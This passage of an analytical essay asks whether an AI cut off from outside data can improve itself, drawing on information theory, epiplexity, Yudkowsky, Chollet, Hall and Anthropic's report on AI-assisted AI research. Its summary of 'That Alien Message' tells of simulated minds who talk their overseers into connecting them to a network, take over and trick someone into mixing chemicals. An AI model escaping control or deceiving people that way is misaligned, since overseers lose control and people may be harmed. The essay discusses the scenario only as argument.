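If the new collection replaces the old one, there is a 37% chance that quaggas disappear in the first round, and later rounds cannot bring them back. If the process continues long enough, the collection will consist of 100 copies of a single sentence.

The outcome changes if each round adds its sentences to the original collection. The quagga sentence may become rarer, but it can't disappear. In the 2024 paper "Is Model Collapse Inevitable?", Gerstgrasser and colleagues proposed accumulating real and synthetic data in this way as a remedy.

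A real language model can produce sentences it has never read, so it won't behave exactly like this. But the example shows that preventing collapse doesn't necessarily require new information. A sealed system could keep a copy of its original data and reuse it in every round. This would preserve the system's information about quaggas without adding to it.

### A key in one of eight drawers

Information theory gives a precise limit on what a sealed system can find out. The theory measures uncertainty in bits. If there are *n* equally likely possibilities, the uncertainty is log₂ *n* bits, so a coin toss has one bit. The mutual information between two things, *X* and *Y*, is the average amount by which knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*:

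I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about *X* at the start, and H(X | Y) is what remains once *Y* is known.

Let *X* be some fact about the world, *Y* everything a system has when somebody seals it, and *Z* whatever the system later works out from *Y*. The data processing inequality states that

if X → Y → Z, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

The arrows mean that *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, so the system gets no further evidence about *X* while it is thinking. It may generate random numbers, as long as they add no information about *X* beyond what *Y* already contains. *Y* must also include everything relevant the system already knows, such as memories and general knowledge.

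Suppose a key is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers, four in a left cabinet and four in a right cabinet. The uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A note then narrows the location to the left cabinet. Four drawers remain, so the uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the note has supplied 1 bit.

The inequality means that no conclusion drawn from the note can contain more than 1 bit of information about where the key is. However long a person thinks, at least 2 bits of uncertainty remain, and the best guess will be right one time in four. Opening all the drawers on the left would remove those 2 bits, and so would a more exact sentence, such as "It's in the third drawer from the top."

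If people usually keep keys in the top drawer, the drawers were not equally likely for anyone who knew this, and that knowledge was already part of *Y*. A person can recall the habit by thinking, but can't establish that way whether this owner followed it.

Factoring 8051 is a different kind of problem. Its prime factors are 83 and 97. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one set of prime factors, so once you know the number, the uncertainty about its factors is zero in the theory's sense. But most people who look at 8051 don't know its factors.

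They can find out by thinking. The slow way is to try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and each following prime, which reaches 83 on the 23rd attempt. A quicker way is to notice that 8051 is 49 less than 8100:

8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97

A person who discovers this trick can also use it on other numbers, such as 8091 = 90² − 3² = 87 × 93. They have gained a lasting ability without receiving any new facts. This is enhancement in the required sense, and the data processing inequality doesn't forbid it.

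Factoring also shows why a model can set itself useful exercises. Multiplying 83 by 97 and checking a proposed factorization of 8051 are both easy, but finding the factors from 8051 alone is harder. Liu and colleagues argue that self-training depends on this imbalance, since a model must be able to set and check problems that it can't yet reliably solve.

### Information that a limited learner can use

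The inequality makes AlphaZero's success puzzling. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, a training method and some random numbers. The rules and the method are both short, so in that sense the trained network contains hardly any new information, yet it plays far better than the untrained one. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this result seems paradoxical because traditional information theory assumes unlimited computation. A player that could calculate every possible game would need only the rules to find the best move.

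They propose a measure called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", for learners that can't do this. Consider all the programs *P* that can predict some data *X* within a fixed limit on computation. The best program is the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record what the program fails to predict. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure the learner can extract. The second term measures what still looks random to the learner.

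A picture of a cat has a lot of structure, because a learner can use patterns such as fur and ears to predict parts of it. If you shuffle the pixels, the picture still takes many bits to record, but there is little to learn from it. An endlessly repeated "01" has little structure and takes few bits to record, because a very short program predicts it perfectly.

The amount of structure also depends on how much computation the learner has. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules determine whether each square of a grid is on or off at the next step. Small patterns called gliders emerge and travel across the grid. A learner with unlimited computation only needs to store the rules and run them, but a more limited learner can do better by also learning how gliders move. The limited learner's best program may therefore be longer than the one that generated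 the data.

Something similar can happen in chess. Training works out consequences of the rules and stores them in AlphaZero's network as patterns it can use quickly, which a limited player would not have time to work out during a game. This adds no information that the rules leave open, so AlphaZero could become a superb player without being able to find out who the human world champion is.

Epiplexity is not a complete measure of intelligence. Finzi and colleagues warn that the structure a model learns may be useless for a particular task. Liu and colleagues add that few researchers have tested the measure. In their small experiments with exercises like those in Absolute Zero, the amount of learnable structure rose and fell during training. They conclude that to keep improving, a system needs to seek outside information and expand its capacity.

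They may be right about current methods, but the inequality alone does not explain why those methods stop improving so early. The answers to mathematical problems follow from axioms, so a system that knows the axioms already has the information needed to solve them. Yet R-Zero peaked after four rounds in Wang and colleagues' test, with plenty of mathematics left to learn. A better method or a larger model might get much further in mathematics without outside data, but neither would help the system find the key.

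### Why pictures face the same limit

The data processing inequality applies whether *Y* is a sentence or a picture. Suppose that instead of the note, somebody has a photograph of the key's owner walking away from the left cabinet with all the drawers closed. If it provides no other clue, the photograph also supplies 1 bit. The person can enlarge it or imagine each drawer in detail, but the key is still equally likely to be in any of the four. Sensory simulation, such as picturing the key in the third drawer, may help them plan how to pick it up, but it can't help them find out where it is.

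A photograph taken with the drawers open would settle the matter, but so would a written list of its pixel values, because the advantage comes from the extra information rather than the format. Tintner could still say that pictures often contain details that people leave out of descriptions, which is a good reason to give a system pictures before sealing it off from outside data.

The limit therefore supports the information claim but not the format claim, because a sealed library can't show where somebody put a key this morning, whether it holds books or films.

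Format can still affect how much a limited learner gets from the same information. Finzi and colleagues note that language models learn better from English text in its normal order than from the same text backwards. Pictures might have a similar advantage for some problems, as they did when Singh and colleagues' models counted rectangles. But Finzi and colleagues also use their measure to help explain why training on text transfers to other tasks more broadly than training on images does, which is the opposite of what Tintner would have expected.

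## Proposals for AI that improves itself

A sealed system can't work out which of the remaining drawers holds the key. But this would stop an AI from improving itself only if the AI were sealed and needed facts of that kind to improve. The best-known proposals don't meet both conditions.

Chalmers (2012), in *The singularity*, divides the basic idea into three steps. First, people build an AI as intelligent as a human. This leads to an AI more intelligent than humans, which leads to one as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. He adds the condition that nothing prevents this, such as a catastrophe or a decision to stop. None of the steps specifies whether the AI has a camera, a body or an internet connection, so Tintner's argument can be an objection only to particular designs that leave these out.

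### Seed AI and a sense for code

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for an AI that is just intelligent enough to start designing better ones. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he described a design for general intelligence with five levels, each of which depends on the one before it:

1. Code, the program that runs everything else.
2. Sensory modalities, such as vision, which turn raw input into features.
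3. Concepts, which the system learns from its sensory experience.
4. Thoughts, which combine concepts.
5. Deliberation, which puts thoughts in sequence.

A sensory modality in this design has layers, like human vision. The first layers detect simple features, such as edges, and later ones use these to detect objects. Yudkowsky wanted the layers to work in reverse as well, so that a system with the concept "striped" could both recognise a striped cup and imagine one. Barsalou's simulators are also used for both recognising and imagining things.

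Seed AI was never meant to rely on symbols alone. Yudkowsky called AI without senses "a bad approach" because researchers had tried it and it hadn't worked. He admitted that this reasoning was too general, since it would also count against AI that didn't walk on two legs, which they had tried too. His main reason was that a mind needs sensory images to form concepts from and to apply those concepts to. He thought early researchers had assumed the senses were irrelevant without asking what they do in human thought and whether something simpler could do the same.

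But he didn't want to copy the human senses. Monkeys and apes use about half their neocortex for vision, and their eyes suit an environment that a young AI doesn't immediately need to understand. He suggested putting the AI in virtual environments and building senses to match. A system in a world of moving numbers, for example, might sense rhythm in sequences but not colour.

He also mentioned a sense for code, which he thought would come late in an AI's development. It was meant to help with the brittleness of ordinary programs. If you change one random bit in a program, it will often crash, but a similar change to a neural network usually makes it only slightly worse. Evolution and any other method that improves a system by trial and error depend on small changes having small effects. Human programmers get round the problem because their ideas about a program tolerate small changes better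 than the program itself does. An AI that perceived code as people perceive a room might notice, without comparing them symbol by symbol, that two long passages do the same job.

Yudkowsky's design fits a version of the format claim in which the images can be of anything, including software. It doesn't fit step 4 of the argument, which ties intelligence to individual bodies, because this AI could improve by getting better at dealing with programs. Language models later weakened the case for building a sense for code, because they learned to write code by predicting text, without being given a separate system for perceiving it. They may have formed a similar system from symbols during training, as the Othello model did with the board.

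### A body as a teaching aid

Ben Goertzel took a middle position in 2004, when he called embodiment "valuable but not necessary". In *Post-Embodied AI*, he divided making an AGI into two stages, writing the initial software and then teaching this "baby mind" about the world. He thought a body mattered mainly in the second stage.

Goertzel accepted that formal logic could in principle express everything people know, provided that human knowledge is finite. The difficulty is getting that knowledge out of people's heads. Cyc, a project to write common sense in logic, had well over a million statements but still lacked much of what a small child knows. It distinguished 14 meanings of "in", none of which quite captured the ordinary one. A system that remembers thousands of cases of one thing being in another can compare a new case with them and also practise on them. Goertzel thought people learn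 to handle abstract relations, such as "because", partly by first handling concrete ones, such as "through".

He expected that teaching an AI by conversation alone would work but be "very, very painfully slow". Language models avoided this problem by training on far more text than any teacher could say, so his practical reason for giving an AI a body is now much weaker. His point about "in" has weakened less, because Xu and colleagues found that models trained only on text agreed least with people on words tied to movement.

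Goertzel also argued against relying too much on a body. His "post-embodied" mind would have a body but would also take in knowledge that did not come from one, like a person with a brain implant connected to the internet. He thought that in most designs an AI would rewrite itself completely only after it had become highly intelligent. By then it would already have learned from whatever body it had. Tintner's argument is weak against a system that has images and goes on to learn from text.

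### Why earlier programs ran out of steam

Researchers have tried to write self-improving programs since the early days of AI. The 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field, had self-improvement on its agenda. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reviewed the half century of failure that led many researchers to call the hope of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy".

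The best-known attempts were AM and Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote before he started Cyc. AM combined mathematical concepts to make new ones and used rules of thumb to decide which were interesting. Eurisko could also change its rules of thumb. Both worked well at first and then stopped finding much.

Hall blames the growing number of combinations that a program must search. Each discovery gives the program more material to combine, and the number of combinations grows faster than the number of discoveries. Ten concepts form 45 pairs, 100 form 4,950, and 1,000 form 499,500. Unless the program gets better at choosing which pairs to try, it spends more and more of its time on useless ones. A program that combined pictures would face the same problem as one that combined symbols, since 1,000 pictures also form 499,500 pairs.

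Another argument for a limit on self-improvement is that a system can learn quickly only if it starts with biases, or assumptions about what it is likely to find, and these make some things hard for it to learn. Hall adds that no known animal improves itself without limit, and that chimpanzees will never build an AI even as clever as themselves.

But Hall points out that evolution faced the same growing search as AM and should have stopped at single-celled life. It didn't, so some technique must keep the search manageable. He finds the example of science even more convincing. A single scientist may get stuck in one way of thinking, but others start from different assumptions, and over centuries the community has shown no sign of a limit to what it can learn. Hall concludes that unlimited improvement is possible but would take a whole community of AIs, each as able as a research scientist,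 so he expected it to happen more slowly than many people feared.

However, both of Hall's examples, evolution and science, draw on outside information. Evolution tests each new design on an organism that lives or dies, and scientists use telescopes and laboratories. The examples show that improvement can continue for a very long time with outside information, which is compatible with the information claim.

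One of his smaller points counts against the format claim. People can learn to work with four-dimensional objects even though nobody can visualise them. A square has 2² = 4 corners and a cube has 2³ = 8, so a four-dimensional cube has 2⁴ = 16. People may find this pattern with the help of pictures of the square and the cube, but they have no picture of the four-dimensional cube.

Hall also expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of AI. But programming has since become one of the things AI does best.

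### The brain in a vat

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen objected to Chalmers's three steps for reasons similar to Tintner's. In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), he argued that intelligence cannot arise in a closed system because it depends on a rich exchange between the senses, the muscles and the outside world. He thought superhuman intelligence could emerge only from a network of people, computers and other technology, which he called the Global Brain.

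Chalmers replied that if bodies and culture are crucial to intelligence, engineers can build them in. They could give the AI a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain together with its physical and cultural surroundings. This would take more computing power than simulating a brain alone, and Chalmers allowed an extra century for it, which he called a seat-of-the-pants estimate. Heylighen had also suggested that values need a rich environment to develop, and that an AI without values would slow down. Chalmers answered that this isn't a problem for an AI that has such an environment.

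The reply works against Heylighen's conclusion, because none of the three steps requires a vat. But of its two options, a robot is better than a simulated environment, because a robot can discover things that nobody knew, while a simulation contains only what its builders put in and whatever follows from that. A simulated village might teach an AI to cooperate or plan a harvest, but it couldn't reveal a disease that its builders had never heard of.

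Heylighen's network also differs less from self-improving AI than he suggested. A company that develops AI already combines people, computers and programs, and its AI systems may do a growing share of the work. If the whole network becomes more intelligent, Chalmers can still say that the AI improved, even if Heylighen is right that no single machine did it.

Another critic, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, argued that a designer would need complete knowledge of itself to design something more intelligent than a human. Chalmers disagreed, because methods such as artificial evolution and machine learning can find designs that nobody fully understands. A designer can also test a change and keep it if it helps, without knowing why it works.

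### An octopus's body and a thousandfold speed-up

François Chollet made a case similar to Heylighen's in a 2017 essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky answered it point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute.

Chollet asked what would happen if somebody put a newborn human brain into an octopus's body. He doubted that it would survive more than a few days, because a human brain is adapted to hands that can grab and eyes in a head that turns. He added that children who grow up in the wild, without human culture, never develop normal human intelligence. If intelligence depends this much on a particular body and upbringing, improving the brain alone can't raise it indefinitely, just as speeding up only the conveyor belt doesn't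 increase a factory's output. Mind, body and environment would have to develop together.

Yudkowsky granted that going from general assumptions to a specific problem takes some experience. He denied that it must take a lot. As an illustration, he used Laplace's rule of succession, a way to predict the flips of a coin that may not be fair. After M heads and N tails, the estimated chance that the next flip is heads is

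(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

He suggested that the part of the brain that controls movement may be like a learner that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. It first estimates a 73% chance of heads. Suppose the coin lands heads only 7% of the time, and 1,000 flips produce 70 heads. The estimate is now (72 + 70 + 1) / (98 + 1,000 + 2) = 143/1,100, or 13%. A learner with no past flips would estimate 71/1,002, or about 7%. The wrong expectations slow the first learner down, but it still gets closer to the truth. A learner that always predicts 73% would never improve. Yudkowsky accepted that human brains might be like this last learner when it comes to octopus arms, but he saw no reason to build an AI that way.

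He guessed that a program might practise on randomly generated bodies for three days and then quickly learn to control any body of the same sort. Liu and colleagues' LocoFormer later did something close to this with legged robots. An octopus arm has no bones or joints and is much harder to simulate, but the legged robots make it hard to argue that a mind must grow up in the body it will use.

Yudkowsky's other main example was AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed the human tradition of Go in three days by playing against itself. He saw no strong reason why an "AGI Zero" couldn't surpass people in the same way at reasoning, scientific investigation or learning from papers and databases. The comparison is reasonable for some kinds of reasoning, such as proving theorems. It is weaker for science, because no rules known in advance determine whether a drug works in the way that the rules of Go determine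 who wins. An AI that reads papers and databases also isn't isolated. Yudkowsky didn't claim that it was, and said he knew of no major technical thinker who believed that problem-solving could go on independently of its environment.

He came closest to addressing isolation when he imagined AI researchers who live in a virtual world and think 1,000 times faster than normal. They have computers but can't do new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that AI research might then go 50 times faster. He thought that making only the computers 1,000 times faster would make research at most 5 times faster.

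The two guesses don't fit together if the researchers keep working in the same way. Suppose they spend a share *t* of their time thinking and the rest waiting for computers. Computers that are 1,000 times faster would then speed up the whole process by

1 / (t + (1 − t)/1,000)

This equals 5 if *t* is about 20%. But if thinking takes only 20% of the time, thinking 1,000 times faster speeds up research by a factor of just 1 / (0.8 + 0.2/1,000), or about 1.25. For the larger guess to hold, waiting must take much less time than this or the researchers must change their methods. Yudkowsky expected them to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner, which would help only to the extent that small experiments can answer the same questions as large ones.

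### Three frames of a falling apple

Some writers expect a sufficiently intelligent mind to need very little contact with the world. The best-known example is Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), set in a world where the average person is as clever as today's brightest students. Stars begin to flicker, one per second, each becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. After about seven weeks, people have received 4,194,304 bits.

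They notice that the bits fall into groups of 32 and that neighbouring groups are similar. The pattern almost repeats after 512 groups, which suggests a picture 512 groups wide and 256 high. The best theory is that it shows objects in five-dimensional space. Ten years later a second picture arrives, then a third, and physicists work out how the objects move. Much later, people discover that aliens are sending the pictures and running the human world as a simulation. They persuade the aliens to connect them to a network and then take over in what the aliens experience as three days.

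In the story, people turn a string of bits into a picture without ever having seen the scene. They use mathematics, because nobody can visualise five dimensions. For more than a million years they can only watch. The story therefore contradicts the format claim and, at first, the action claim, but not the information claim. Yudkowsky accepts that one more bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, but he thinks people make such poor use of their senses that the limit hardly matters.

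His boldest claim is that a superintelligence watching a webcam would be considering Einstein's general theory of relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. Three frames are the fewest that can show the apple speeding up, because two give only one distance. At 30 frames a second, an apple that starts from rest at the first frame falls 0.54 cm by the second and another 1.63 cm by the third.

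A computational physicist who writes as titotal argues that the claim is wrong, or at least misleading. The AI could tell from the frames that the apple accelerates, but not why. The room could be inside a spaceship that is speeding up, or the ground could pull on everything with the same force. To reach Newton's theory, in which all masses attract each other, the AI would have to suppose that there is an enormous mass out of view. Two apples falling side by side would seem to be evidence against this theory, since they don't visibly move towards each other. If each weighs 0.1 kg and they are half a metre apart, their attraction would move each of them about a nanometre in ten seconds, far less than a gentle breeze would. (The original article gives a tenth of that distance, apparently because of an error in the apples' mass, but a webcam couldn't detect either.)

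The change in gravity with height is also invisible. In Newton's theory, gravity gets slightly stronger as the apple approaches the ground. Over a fall of 2 m, the apple travels only about 0.2 micrometres further than it would under a constant force. If the same 2 m fills a picture 480 pixels high, each pixel covers about 4 mm, roughly 20,000 times that difference.

Probability theory explains why a more intelligent observer doesn't escape this problem. To compare two theories, A and B, it multiplies the odds before the observation by how much better A predicted what happened:

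new odds = old odds × P(frames | A) / P(frames | B)

If both theories predict the same pixels, the fraction equals 1, and the odds stay the same however long the observer thinks and however many such frames it sees. Only the old odds can favour one theory, and these depend on how simple each theory is. Yudkowsky thinks the true laws of physics are simple enough to stand out, but titotal thinks simplicity favours a constant downward pull over a theory that needs a vast unseen mass.

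The disagreement is partly about what Yudkowsky claimed. He wrote only that relativity would be a hypothesis under direct consideration, and perhaps not the leading one. A mind that can list every simple theory would have relativity on its list, but the list is of little practical use until something narrows it down. Scientists did this with measurements they could not have made by looking more closely at an apple. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses with a 160 kg ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind. Astronomers tested relativity by measuring the orbit of Mercury and the bending of starlight during an eclipse.

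The article's pictures of an apple and some grass were also computer graphics, made with software that included neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity. A mind that deduced relativity from those pictures would have been wrong about the world they came from.

The critic concedes that an AI could work out physics far faster than people did if it had the same experimental results, and that a real AGI would have much more to go on than two or three frames. Yudkowsky's story also gives its characters more than that. They already have mathematics and centuries of science when the first star flickers, and they have to revise the physics they inferred from the first two pictures when they see the third. They also end up relying on others for experiments and physical work, since they read the aliens' physics papers and trick somebody into mixing chemicals for them.

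### One round of AI research

The AI systems that do AI research today are much less isolated than the people in the story. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company uses its Claude models to develop new ones. It divides the work into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, which includes deciding what to try.

Whenever it releases a model, Anthropic gives it a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. *The Research Loop*, a blog post about the company's report, describes the test as a small version of the research process. With invented numbers, one round might go like this:

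1. **Propose a change.** The training program takes 60 minutes. The model suggests processing 64 examples at a time instead of 8.
2. **Run the code.** The new version trains the small AI from the beginning.
3. **Measure.** Training now takes 40 minutes, and the small AI still makes few enough mistakes to pass the check.
4. **Keep or discard.** The new version becomes the starting point for the next round.

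In the next round, the model might remove half the layers of the small AI. Training would then take only 20 minutes, but the model would discard the change if the small AI made too many mistakes. The speedups multiply, so ten successful changes that each make the program 1.5 times faster would together make it about 58 times faster.

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times.

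In each round, the model gets feedback from outside itself, whereas R-Zero had only its own answers. If the model wrongly predicts that a change will save time, the measured running time shows the error. Some of this feedback is only calculation, since the program, the data and the random numbers determine how well the small AI performs. But the running time also depends on the particular machine, including how fast its chips are and how they move data. These are facts about individual physical objects, so the information claim applies even here. The model gets them as numbers by running programs, without needing to see or touch the computer.

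This cycle supports the action claim, though not in the way Tintner would want. The model proposes something, acts and observes the result, but it acts only on software. It therefore belongs in the row for interaction with software in the table of degrees of isolation, one level short of a physical body.

The speed-ups are also limited evidence of self-improvement. The test uses a small AI, and its starting program may have had much room for improvement. People chose the goal and wrote the check for the results. The average speed-up didn't rise from 3 to 52 because a model rewrote itself. Anthropic developed the later model over the intervening months with people, new computation and help from earlier models, and the published averages don't show how much each contributed.

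A faster program doesn't speed up a whole project by the same amount. If half of a project's time goes on running the training program, making that program 52 times faster speeds up the project by

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/52) ≈ 1.96

Even an infinitely fast program would only double the speed of research. People would still need time to choose questions, interpret results and wait for other experiments, unless AI took over those jobs too.

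Anthropic reports that AI is taking over some of the tasks involved in developing AI. The company says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's software in May 2026. It also cites a benchmark on reproducing results, on which AI systems' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later. METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, estimated that Mythos Preview could complete tasks of 16 hours or more, close to the longest METR could measure.

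According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, each Anthropic engineer contributed about eight times as many lines of code in the second quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2023. In April 2026, the company released more than 800 fixes to the interface that other programs use to access its models. The fixes reduced errors by a factor of 1,000, and engineers estimated that people working without AI would have needed four years to make them.

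Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since a good programmer sometimes improves a program by deleting half of it. The reduction in errors is better evidence because it concerns what the software does. Reducing errors also required contact with the world, because a company can't fully know which errors customers run into until they use the product.

The figures on code and errors come from Anthropic, which has an interest in making its products look capable. But even if the figures are overstated, a system that works mainly through text and code now helps make its successors.

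### Which improvements need a laboratory

An AI can test some improvements entirely on existing computers, but others require someone to make, measure or try out something physical.

| Improvement | How to test it | Does it need a physical experiment? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster training code | Run it and time it | No, apart from running a computer |
| A better way to train models | Train small models with and without it | No, but it may take a lot of computing power |
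| A new mathematical proof | Check it with Lean | No |
| Answers that people find more useful | Ask people or observe what they do | No, but it needs contact with people |
| A faster chip | Simulate the design, then make and measure it | Yes, if it uses new materials or methods |
| A robot hand that can shape mud | Practise with mud or a very good simulator | Yes, at least to build the simulator |
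| A new drug | Test it on cells, animals and people | Yes |

The first three rows are enough to refute step 4 of the argument. If an AI finds a better way to train models, its successor may be able to solve new kinds of problems in mathematics and programming. That would be a lasting gain in ability, achieved without showing the AI any physical objects.

Such gains may still slow down. Small models can be a misleading guide to large ones, so at some point researchers have to train a large one. If they need more chips for this, somebody has to build factories and power stations. But a shortage of chips is different from a shortage of experience, because a system may have identified exactly which experiment to run and still lack the computing power to run it.

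Chips are an intermediate case. An AI can rearrange the parts of a chip in a simulator because engineers have already measured how the materials behave. If it proposes a material that nobody has made, the simulator can only extrapolate from similar materials. The prediction may be right, but the AI can't be sure until somebody makes a sample and measures it. The AI can then read the measurements as a table of numbers, which doesn't require a robot body.

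Physical tests also take time, however fast an AI thinks. An AI might design 1,000 batteries in an afternoon and predict how long each would last. It can then test a battery by heating it and charging it quickly to imitate five years of use in a car, but somebody has to check those tests against batteries that really are five years old.
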